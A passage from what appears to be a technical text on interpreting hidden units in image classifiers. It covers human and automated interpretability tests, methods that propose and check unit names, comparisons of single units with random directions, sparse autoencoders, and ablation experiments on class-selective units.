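| None | 60% | 62% |

The workers were equally accurate with synthetic images and photographs, and only seven percentage points more accurate with either than with no references. Simple rules that ignore the unit were nearly as accurate. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which the square hid the more uniform area. People who seem to understand a unit may therefore be relying mostly on a general sense of what is important in a photograph.

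A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters, so a better-shaped cover might make the task easier. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. It also varied a lot between units, and for one unit people did clearly worse than chance.

The first section described a related test by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in which people saw examples from both ends of a unit's ranking and chose which of two uncovered photographs activated the unit more. It mainly examined whether larger models have units that are easier to understand. It covered 767 units in nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and included models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to understand.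 The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. In this task, real photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every model.

In two of the models, they also made the task harder by taking the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very top, while keeping the examples the same. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step and continued to fall, and with synthetic examples it was soon close to chance. The test would be unfair if images at the 95th percentile activated the unit for a different reason from the top ones. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of high values. This makes a sudden change in what activates the unit less likely but can't rule it out, since two overlapping groups of images can also produce a single peak. The units that were easiest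 to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easiest at lower percentiles.

These results favour real images over synthetic ones for a small classifier. They also suggest an easy way to check any proposed reading, which is to show a colleague the row and then ask them to order pairs of held-out images, including pairs from the middle of the ranking.

### Replacing people with a similarity model

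Testing people is expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the photograph task using DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of examples E. For a strongly activating test image q⁺ and a weakly activating one q⁻, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

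p = sigmoid(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The probability p is high if q⁺ looks more like the strong examples and q⁻ more like the weak ones. The constant α sets how confident the estimate is and is the only number fitted to human answers. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

Across the units from the 2023 experiment, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Each unit's human accuracy is a noisy average of about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.82. The score also worked on previously untested units. Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two models and gave them to 236 people, who did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. They then computed the score for more than 70 million units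 in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

A high score means that the unit's top images look like each other and unlike its bottom images, but it doesn't show which shared property activates the unit. The invented unit that responds to sky would probably score very well because airplanes in flight look much alike. People would predict its extreme activations correctly while believing that it detects airplanes. A coherent row is also weak evidence because random directions can produce one.

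### Methods that propose and check names

In several recent methods, researchers propose a name and then test it on images that weren't used to choose it. For each cluster of cropped top images described earlier, Ji and colleagues use CLIP, an image-and-text model, to find the two best matches in a list of 3,000 common words. A text-to-image generator then makes pictures of each name. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one unit of a ResNet-18, two candidate names both seemed to suit the top images, but "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%.

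Their average rate on ResNet-50 is 86%, as mentioned earlier, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. But they discard every name with a below-average rate and recompute the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without the checking step, their average is 73%, which is fairer to compare with 58%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from dropping bad names rather than finding better ones. Dropping bad names is still useful, as long as the report also states how many units end up without a name.

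The activation rate is a form of precision, measured on generated pictures. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out images that activate the unit without fitting the name. It also depends on the generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generator's pictures, the average rate fell to 75%.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) checked names on photographs from the web. They studied the 64 units of a late layer in a network trained to tell apart ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and snowy mountains. They used automated reasoning over a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts to find names that separate each unit's high-activation images from its low-activation ones. They then collected up to 100 Google images for each name and split them into two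 sets. They accepted a name if at least 80% of the images in the first set activated the unit, which confirmed names for 32 units. For 29 of those, a statistical test on the second set also found higher activations than on images collected for other names.

Some of the confirmed names are convincing. The unit named "crosswalk" had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalk images and zero on the others. "Fence" is less convincing, with medians of 3.07 on fence images and 1.61 on the others, and one of the two units named "cars" failed the statistical test. Six units were named "snowy mountain", which is almost the name of one of the ten classes. Another was named "broccoli, cheese", and 94% of the images found for that name activated it. A unit specifically for broccoli would be surprising in a scene classifier, so this one seems more likely to respond to something broader that pictures of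 food have in common. A test that uses only images of broccoli and cheese can't show that the name is too narrow.

An image generator or a web search will mostly return airplanes in flight if the prompt is just "airplane". The invented unit would be highly active on these pictures, so the name "airplane" would pass the test even if the unit responds only to sky. Better prompts would be "an airplane in a hangar" and "an empty sky", because they separate the airplane from the sky.

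*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the test results to improve the name. The method starts with a list of ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the unit and five chosen at random, each with the unit's average activation on generated pictures of that class. A language model proposes a new name based on the list. An image generator then draws five pictures of it, and the new name is added to the list with the unit's average activation on those pictures as its score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more name that summarises the best three, and the method keeps the name with the highest score.

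For one unit of a ResNet-50, the list began with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. Even a sensible generalisation needs a test. Another unit's two best names were "hen" (1.48) and "feather boa" (1.36), so the language model proposed "feathers", which scored 0.26. Either the unit doesn't respond to feathers as such, or the generator draws isolated feathers so differently that they don't activate it.

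The names selected by this search do much better on generated pictures than on real photographs. Averaged over six networks, a generated picture of the selected name activated the unit more than a random photograph did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. But on real photographs, the correlation between the unit's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the photograph fits the name was only 0.047. Choosing the best name from the initial list, without proposals from the language model, gave 90% on generated pictures and a correlation of 0.045 on real photographs. The language model's new names therefore described stronger triggers, but hardly improved the prediction of activations on real photographs. Joining the three best names with "and" helped more, raising the correlation to 0.072.

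Zaigrajew and colleagues report other failures. The search tends to follow the most promising meaning and neglect the rest. For one unit, it settled on "weightlifting" and left the unit's response to pool tables unexplored. The language model sometimes proposes a name already on the list. The generator can't draw an abstract name such as "weighted axis", and both models may lack the knowledge needed for specialised images such as medical scans.

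### Removing the named object

Editing a photograph avoids some of these problems, because everything except the named object should stay the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and told an image-editing model to remove whatever the unit's name referred to. When the model removed a volcano from a photograph, the activation of the unit named "volcano" fell almost to zero. The same happened with a steam train.

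Their less successful examples show how much such results depend on the editor. Sometimes it left part of the object in place, so the activation stayed high for reasons unrelated to the name, and sometimes it changed other things in the scene. For one unit, an edit raised the activation in one photograph out of six. The edited photograph could also have a different resolution from the original, which alone may lower the activation. They noticed this when they increased the number of edits, and recommend checking the images by hand.

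Two comparisons would catch most of these errors. Running a photograph through the editor with an instruction that changes nothing important shows how much the editing alone changes the activation. Removing something else of similar size from the same photograph shows whether any large change would have the same effect.

A fall in activation isn't enough to confirm a name, even when the edit is perfect. Removing the airplane from a typical photograph of an airplane in the sky would lower the invented unit's activation from 0.90 to 0.80, and someone who tested only "airplane" might take that as support. But keeping the airplane and replacing the sky with a hangar wall would lower it from 0.90 to 0.35. It is more useful to compare the effects of removing each candidate. A fourth version, with neither airplane nor sky, completes the two-by-two table from a single photograph.

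Editing is harder on CIFAR-10 because the available editors work on much larger photographs. One has to enlarge the image, edit it and shrink it again, and the resizing alone can alter the fine texture that a unit may depend on. The unedited image should therefore go through the same resizing before the comparison. For Chen and colleagues' airplane classifier, one also has to recount the patches in the edited image, and a visible seam around the edit would add patches that the original did not have. Covering the airplane with sky copied from elsewhere in the same photograph keeps most of the new patches realistic.

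## Comparing single units with random directions

A hidden unit's top inputs can look alike, and a name for them can pass every test, even if the unit is no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of units. We can check this by ranking the same images by a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the hidden units. If the top images for random directions are as coherent as those for single units, the coherence comes from the latent representation as a whole.

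### The original experiment

To make a random direction, we draw a random number v_k for each hidden unit and give each image the score v_1 g_1(x) + … + v_K g_K(x). Setting one of these numbers to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues made rows of the top MNIST test images for single units of an MNIST network and for random directions in it.

The rows for random directions looked as coherent as those for units. One contained 5s and a single 0, another only 2s, and another a mixture of 3s and 2s. The labels were also similar, such as "lower left loop" for one direction. The result was the same for AlexNet with the ImageNet validation images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in single units.

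They compared single units with random directions by eye, using four rows of images of each kind for MNIST. They reported no measure of coherence and didn't say whether the people judging the rows knew where each came from. They could easily have missed a moderate advantage for single units. But even a few coherent rows from random directions show that coherence alone doesn't make a unit special.

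### Why almost any direction can give a coherent row

Training a classifier tends to cluster images of the same class in the latent representation. Along almost any direction, one cluster then lies further out than the others, so its images rank highest.

Suppose a probe set has ten classes of 1,000 images. Along some direction, the class averages have a standard deviation of 3, and the images in each class have a standard deviation of 1 around their own average. If both are normally distributed, the highest of the ten averages is typically 0.54 standard deviations, or about 3 × 0.54 = 1.6, above the second highest.

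The ten highest images of the leading class are at least 2.33 above their class average. To reach that level, an image of the runner-up class must be 2.33 + 1.61 = 3.94 above its own average. The probability of that is about 0.00004, so we expect only 0.04 such images among 1,000, and the top ten would nearly always come from a single class.

In roughly a quarter of directions, the gap between the first two classes is below 0.5. At a gap of 0.5, about two of the top ten images come from the runner-up, which would give a row like the mixture of 3s and 2s.

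Even much weaker clustering produces rows dominated by one class:

| Spread of class averages (spread within a class = 1) | Share of variance between classes | Images of the leading class in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 | 90% | 10 |

The last column assumes typical gaps between the classes. For a real network, the share of variance that lies between classes is easy to compute by adding up the variances of all the units, and random directions have about the same share on average. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large share, because the classes may differ in only a few dimensions while the images vary widely in the others.

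Top inputs that all come from one class are therefore weak evidence that a unit is special. The same problem affects a common measure called semantic consistency, which *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines as the share of top inputs that belong to the most common class among them. In the example above, a random direction would score close to 100%.

Chen and colleagues' airplane classifier only has to separate airplanes from everything else. If airplanes form one cluster and the other nine classes form another, the images that activate a random direction most will be airplanes for about half of all directions and a mixture of the other classes for the rest. The published rows for single units also show either airplanes or a mixture of classes.

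### Why the score doesn't favour any axes

The final step of the classifier gives no reason to prefer single units either. In vector notation, the score is f(x) = wᵀg(x) + b, where g(x) is the list of activations and w the list of readout weights. Take any invertible K-by-K matrix A, replace g by Ag, and replace w by the inverse transpose of A times w. The score is then

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)ᵀ(Ag) + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ag + b = wᵀg + b

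so it stays the same for every image. The new coordinates are mixtures of the old units, with different top inputs and different readout weights.

Take units A and C from the made-up classifier for 0s, and replace them with their sum and their difference:

| Coordinate | Readout weight | Mean on 0s minus mean on the rest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.55 | 0.825 |
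| A + C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| A − C | 1.75 | 1.35 | 2.3625 |

Both pairs add 2.425 to the gap between the average scores on 0s and on other digits. In the original pair, A accounts for 66% of this and C for 34%. In the new pair, A − C accounts for 97%. A statement such as "two units separate the 0s" therefore depends partly on the coordinates we chose.

If A is a rotation, its inverse transpose is A itself, so the sum of the squared readout weights doesn't change. A penalty on that sum is therefore the same for the original units and the rotated ones.

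### What can make single units special

The computation before the final step distinguishes the units, because a sigmoid or ReLU acts on each unit separately. Rotating the input sums and then applying a ReLU gives a different result from applying the ReLU and then rotating, so a network with one hidden layer usually can't produce a rotated version of its latent representation just by changing its pixel weights.

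In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain how ReLUs could favour the unit axes. If two units have input sums evenly spread around zero, half of the images make exactly one sum positive. The ReLU sets the other to zero, so these images lie on the active unit's axis and only that unit can represent them. Klindt and colleagues therefore expected units that are often active alone to be more interpretable. As they expected, units in a CIFAR-10 network whose activity followed the rest of the layer had less similar top inputs. The argument is weaker for wide layers. With 60 independent units, practically no image would activate exactly one, so training would first have to make the activations sparse.

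Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the effect of the activation function directly. He trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST and CIFAR images, using activation functions that acted along axes seldom aligned with individual units. He then rotated a narrow cone through the latent space and measured how many images had activations inside it. Before training, the activations clustered around neither set of axes, but after training they clustered around the activation function's axes and not the unit axes.

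The measured layer had no activation function of its own before it, so the clustering must have come from what the encoder learned. This is good evidence that activation functions cause alignment, at least in small autoencoders. It does not show whether each axis has a meaning that people can recognise.

Some sparsity penalties also favour particular axes. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the activations. If an image activates one unit at 1 and another at 0, the penalty is 1. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives both an absolute value of 0.71 and raises the penalty to 1.41, while the sum of squares stays at 1. Requiring activations to be non-negative can have a similar effect, because most rotations of sparse activations make some of them negative. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) added this requirement to a method that learns from images without class labels,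 and found that it improved semantic consistency over the standard method.

Dropout on hidden units also singles out the unit axes, because it deletes individual coordinates, but it doesn't necessarily make the units easier to interpret. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet to classify scenes and randomly deleted half of the channels in the last convolutional layer during training. The layer had far fewer interpretable units than the same layer trained without dropout, and the information about each class was spread over more units. This makes sense, since a network can classify better with channels missing if the remaining channels carry the same information.

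Of these influences, only the elementwise nonlinearity is clearly present in Chen and colleagues' classifiers. The researchers deleted input features rather than hidden units, and penalized the weights rather than the activations.

### Evidence that units differ from random directions

The strongest evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They used photographs labelled with objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then calculated the intersection over union with each concept, which is the area where the marked places and the concept overlap divided by the total area covered by either. A channel counted as a detector of its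 best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04.

They applied this to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the layer's activations at random and repeated the measurement. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated activations contain the same information, since undoing the rotation gives the original network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant loss in both networks tested.

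*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* later found many more such units. Among the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, it found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A unit can pass the 4% threshold and still be a poor match, and even the airplane unit described in the first section reached only 9.0%. The paper also gives no such count for random directions, so the evidence that units are special comes mainly from the rotation experiments.

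Zhou and colleagues removed channels one at a time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For over half of the channels, accuracy on at least one scene class fell by more than 10%. With 365 classes, the largest drop for any class would be fairly high by chance alone, so they also removed random directions in the same way. Removing these had less concentrated effects on particular classes, both in AlexNet and in a ResNet-18. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

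These findings are compatible with the coherent rows from random directions. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top images look alike, and class clusters can make them look alike in any direction. Bau and colleagues asked whether high activations coincide with a labelled thing inside the image. A random mixture of 256 channels is active wherever any of its heavily weighted channels are, so it is much less likely than a single channel to follow the outline of a lamp. In a small classifier, the class labels in the top row don't help to distinguish units from random directions, but finer tests might.

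### Principal components and non-negative factors

Random directions are a weak competitor in one respect, because nobody chose them to be meaningful. Several methods search for better axes.

We can compute principal components for the activations as well as for the contributions. Each component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's sign is arbitrary, so we need examples from both ends. The averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so if most of the variance lies between classes, the first nine components mainly separate groups of classes.

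Requiring directions to be at right angles can make a method miss some properties, as Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They built 28 artificial filters that responded to stripes and differed in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead, recovered all three, while non-negative factorisation recovered none. The researchers judged this by looking at synthetic images for each component, and they warn that people notice the properties they expect to find.

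Non-negative factorisation approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table gives the weight of each unit in each factor, and the other gives the weight of each factor in each image. Because factors can't cancel one another, each tends to correspond to a part or group. Sorting images by their weight on a factor gives its top inputs, just as sorting them by a unit's activation does for the unit.

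Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes arranged in 20 broader groups. They factorised the pixels and the activations of several layers together, then listed the top classes and images for each of 20 factors. These are some of the factors:

| Factor | Top classes | Most active broader group |
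|---|---|---|
| 3 | willow, maple, pine, oak | trees |
| 7 | oak, willow, maple, pine | trees |
| 4 | shark, dolphin, whale | fish and aquatic mammals |
| 8 | telephone, cockroach, cup | household electrical devices |
| 13 | motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | vehicles |

The network never saw the broader groups during training, so the grouping of the trees is a real finding about its latent representation. The names are less reliable, since "Household electrical devices" doesn't explain the cockroach and two factors have the same name even though they must differ in some way. Saini and Papalexakis don't compare the factors with single units or random directions. Related classes probably lie close together in the latent space. If so, a random direction would often put several of them at the top too.

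They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ran CIFAR-100 images through it. One factor combined pickup trucks, motorcycles, buses and tanks, and another combined whales, rockets, dolphins and the sea. The second factor might be about blue backgrounds or smooth, pointed shapes. Running a second dataset through a small classifier is an easy way to see how it treats objects it never saw in training, such as pickup trucks.

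Even simple clustering can find directions whose top images are more alike than those of single units. Klindt and colleagues sorted the activations in an early layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 into 256 clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They then used another network to measure how similar the top five images for each direction were. The cluster directions scored higher on average than the layer's 256 units, and higher than principal components, independent components and non-negative factors. But each cluster groups images with similar activations in that layer, so some of the similarity among the top images comes from the method itself.

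### Sparse autoencoders on image models

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier learn their own axes. They encode the latent representation as a long list of feature values, most of which are zero. Each feature has a learned direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature values, reconstructs the representation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders greatly improve monosemanticity scores on CLIP. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the two images' activations. The similarities come from a separate image model, DINOv2. The best single unit in each layer scored 0.01. In autoencoders with as many features as the layer has units, the best features scored 0.57 to 0.86. With 64 times as many features, the best score reached 1.00.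 When people chose the more coherent of two sets of top images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

The contrast with single units is probably exaggerated. The score first rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A typical unit is somewhat active on nearly every image, so ordinary images count heavily and the score stays near the average similarity of unrelated images, even if the unit's top inputs look alike. The best score in a layer also tends to rise with the number of features because there are more candidates.

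*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score also depends strongly on which image model is used to measure the similarity. Some models place all images in roughly the same direction from the origin, which makes any two images look similar and inflates the score.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with a prediction test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). In the test, a language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations, guesses what the feature responds to, and predicts its activations on other images. The test's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Shuffling the captions reduced this correlation from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry the relevant information.

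Three types of autoencoder were trained on each of nine combinations of image model and dataset. The sparsest type ranked last on the monosemanticity score in all nine cases, but first on the prediction score in six. Across all 27 autoencoders, the two scores were not strongly correlated.

Part of the disagreement may come from a formula in the 2025 paper. The paper describes a weighted average, but the printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001, so the published scores near 1 must come from a different calculation. Chiaburu and colleagues' averages run from 0.0004 to 0.106 and are lowest for the sparsest autoencoders, as the printed formula would predict. If they used it, their low scores reflect sparsity more than coherence.

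Learned axes need a random baseline as much as single units do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In repeated runs on other tests, full training often gave a small but statistically significant advantage.

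They also compared trained autoencoders with entirely random ones on CLIP by looking at images, the same method used in the MNIST comparison thirteen years earlier. Some trained features had clearer meanings at two of the four layers, but many at the other two remained ambiguous.

The directions an autoencoder learns aren't unique either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features, although the overlap was larger for smaller models. Someone who replaces a classifier's 60 units with autoencoder features should therefore train the autoencoder at least twice and check which features appear every time.

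### A baseline for a small classifier

The comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made by eye is easy to repeat with scores. It needs two sets of control rows, one from random directions in the trained network and one from the units of an untrained network:

```
drop units that hardly affect the score
for each remaining unit k:
    z[k] = (activation - average) / standard deviation
for each random direction:
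    v = one normally distributed random number per unit
    score[x] = sum of v[k] * z[k] on image x
    make a row of images, as for a single unit
build the same network with new random weights, untrained
make the same rows for its units
shuffle all the rows and hide where each came from
```

Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation matters most for ReLUs, whose scale is arbitrary. Without it, a unit with activations ten times larger than the rest would dominate every random direction, and the control rows would look like that unit's own row. Units that hardly vary have to be removed first, because the division would magnify their tiny differences.

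An untrained network can be used to estimate how much coherence comes from the images themselves. A unit with one layer of random pixel weights can still rank similar digits together, because digits of the same class share many pixels. In Klindt and colleagues' experiment, the top images for cluster directions were more predictable than those for single units even before training. Training changed the kind of similarity, as colour was the best predictor for the untrained network and class labels became a better one after training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) similarly found that autoencoder features from untrained language models could score almost as well as those from trained ones.

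The people scoring the rows should see them in pairs, one from a unit and one from a control, without knowing which is which, and choose the row that is easier to describe. If they choose the unit's row 50% of the time, the test shows no difference. With 60 pairs, random choices would pick the unit's row 39 times or more in only about one experiment out of 70. In a stricter version, people write a name for each row, and the experimenters then test how well the name predicts activations on held-out images.

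Both versions should include every unit that passed the first check, because comparing the six neatest units with six random directions would favour the units. The control rows should use the same layout as the unit rows, including images from the middle and bottom of the ranking.

Class clusters will still make many rows coherent, so it helps to repeat the comparison within a single class. For a digit classifier, we can rank only the 2s, first by each unit and then by each random direction. All the rows then contain the same digit, and a unit's row can be more coherent than the random directions' rows only if its top 2s share something more specific, such as a looped base.

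## Removing units to test their role

If a classifier uses a hidden unit, fixing that unit at a constant should make the classifier worse. This method, called ablation, tests directly whether the classifier uses the unit. A row of top inputs can't do that, even if it is coherent and compares well with rows for random directions.

### How ablation works

The procedure runs the test images through the network once for each unit:

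```
run the test set through the complete network
record accuracy and average loss, overall and for each class
for each unit k:
    fix g_k at zero, or at its average activation
    run the test set again
    record the same numbers
    list the images that changed between right and wrong
```

We can calculate the effect of removing a unit from the last hidden layer without running the network again. The score f(x) is a sum of contributions, so setting unit k to zero lowers it by exactly w_k g_k(x). The answer changes only if this takes the score across zero. If an image has a score of 0.56, removing a unit that contributes 0.6 changes the answer, but removing one that contributes 0.5 doesn't. In a network with several classes, removing unit k makes the winning class c lose to class d only if (w_kc − w_kd) g_k(x) is larger than c's lead over d. Removing a unit from an earlier layer also affects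 the units after it, so we have to run the images through the network again.

Sigmoid and ReLU activations are never negative, so zeroing a unit with a positive weight can only lower scores. A yes-or-no airplane classifier may then reject airplanes it used to accept, but it may also stop mistaking other things for airplanes. Accuracy can therefore only fall on airplanes and only rise on other photographs, so overall accuracy may hardly change.

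Chen and colleagues' airplane classifier has small readout weights, so zeroing one unit can change the answer only for images with scores between −0.2 and 0.2. This is true whatever appears in the images that activate the unit most.

### Zero or the average

The made-up classifier for 0s from the section on contributions shows why the choice of constant matters. Unit A had a weight of 2.0 and separated 0s from other digits well. Unit B had a weight of 3.0 but was almost equally active on every digit. With an offset of −2.6, and with 0s making up 10% of the images, ablation gives these average scores:

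| | 0s | Other digits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete classifier | 1.32 | −1.26 | 2.58 |
| B set to zero | −0.78 | −3.30 | 2.52 |
| B set to its average | 1.27 | −1.25 | 2.52 |
| A set to zero | −0.48 | −1.46 | 0.98 |
| A set to its average | −0.12 | −1.10 | 0.98 |

Setting B to zero lowers the scores of all digits by about the same amount. This makes B look essential because the score of the average 0 falls below the threshold, but a larger offset would bring it back above. Setting B to its average shows that the classifier barely needs B to tell digits apart. Replacing a unit with any constant removes its contribution to the gap between the digits' scores, and the choice of constant only moves all the scores up or down together. In the last hidden layer, zero and the average therefore give identical results if we refit the offset after each removal.

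If the offset stays fixed, setting a sigmoid unit to its average is better than setting it to zero, because only the effect of zeroing depends on the unit's arbitrary sign.

For ReLU networks, the evidence is mixed on whether to set removed units to zero or to their averages. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from CIFAR-10 networks and found that setting them to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU may be off for most images, so zero is its usual value and its average is one it rarely takes. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result in general. In their networks, the better choice depended on the activation function, the form of regularisation and the order of removal. Both groups used zero for their main experiments.

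### When two units do the same job

Suppose an image has a score of 1.0. Two units with identical activations contribute 0.8 each, and everything else, including the offset, contributes −0.6.

| Units removed | Score | Answer | Hinge loss (margin 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | yes | 0 |
| Either one | 0.2 | yes | 0.8 |
| Both | −0.6 | no | 1.6 |

Someone who removes one unit at a time and records only accuracy would conclude that neither unit matters, although the answer depends on the pair. Recording the loss would reveal the problem here, but not on an image that started with a score of 3.0. Removing both units would leave that image with a score of 1.4, still past the margin, so its loss would stay at zero.

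Testing every pair of units is feasible for a small classifier. The 60 units of the classifier for 0s form 1,770 pairs, and stored activations are enough to compute the result of removing each pair. Testing every larger group is impractical, since there are about 75 billion groups of ten alone. Researchers therefore usually rank the units by some measure and remove them cumulatively in that order. Amjad and colleagues preferred this to single removals because their networks had many more units than necessary. They cite an earlier MNIST experiment in which removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

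Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout on hidden units can create duplicate units, because copies protect the network against losing a unit. A unit in such a network may look unimportant when removed only because training also produced a copy of it.

### The dispute over class-selective units

A unit whose top images all come from one class often has high class selectivity, and one might expect removing it to do more damage than removing a unit that responds to everything. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks for MNIST, 11-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one unit or channel at a time to zero and measured the effect on the test loss. They then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the units by selectivity with their order by damage. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is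 the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095 on MNIST, where many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Mutual information with the class was no better at predicting the effect of removal.

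Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the input that most activates a single unit, may be misleading. They limited this conclusion to selectivity for classes because they hadn't measured selectivity for simpler features such as edges or textures.

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In their AlexNet trained to classify scenes, the images that most activated one channel showed beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Because the network has 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

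As in the earlier finding, removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but it did more damage to the worst-affected class. This can happen because a selective channel concentrates its effect on a few classes, while a less selective one may cause small losses on many.

It is often hard to predict which class loses the most accuracy when a channel is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from a channel's selectivity for every class, using channels from three networks, and tested it on channels from two others. It was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes, so selectivity is informative. The bed channel shows one reason for the errors. A bed is evidence for several kinds of room, so the class most common among the channel's top images may not be the one that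 depends on it most.

Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in groups, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered accuracy on a given class the most. On average, removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by 28% and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random channels made almost no difference. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated if they chose the channels using the same images they used to measure it. Even so, the information about a class seems to be spread over a modest number of channels rather than held in one.

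### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the weak relation between selectivity and damage, which is that units in different layers aren't comparable. Here are six invented units, three from each of two layers:

| | First layer | First layer | First layer | Second layer | Second layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
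| Damage when removed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because the second layer is more selective but removing its units does less damage. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Morcos and colleagues found that, in real networks, selectivity rises with depth and removing early units does more damage. Amjad and colleagues trained 50 MNIST networks for each setting, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and removed units in order of mutual information, lowest first. When they ranked both layers together, removing units in this order did more damage than removing them at random. With dropout, accuracy collapsed as the number of removed units approached 100, because by then they had removed almost the whole first layer.

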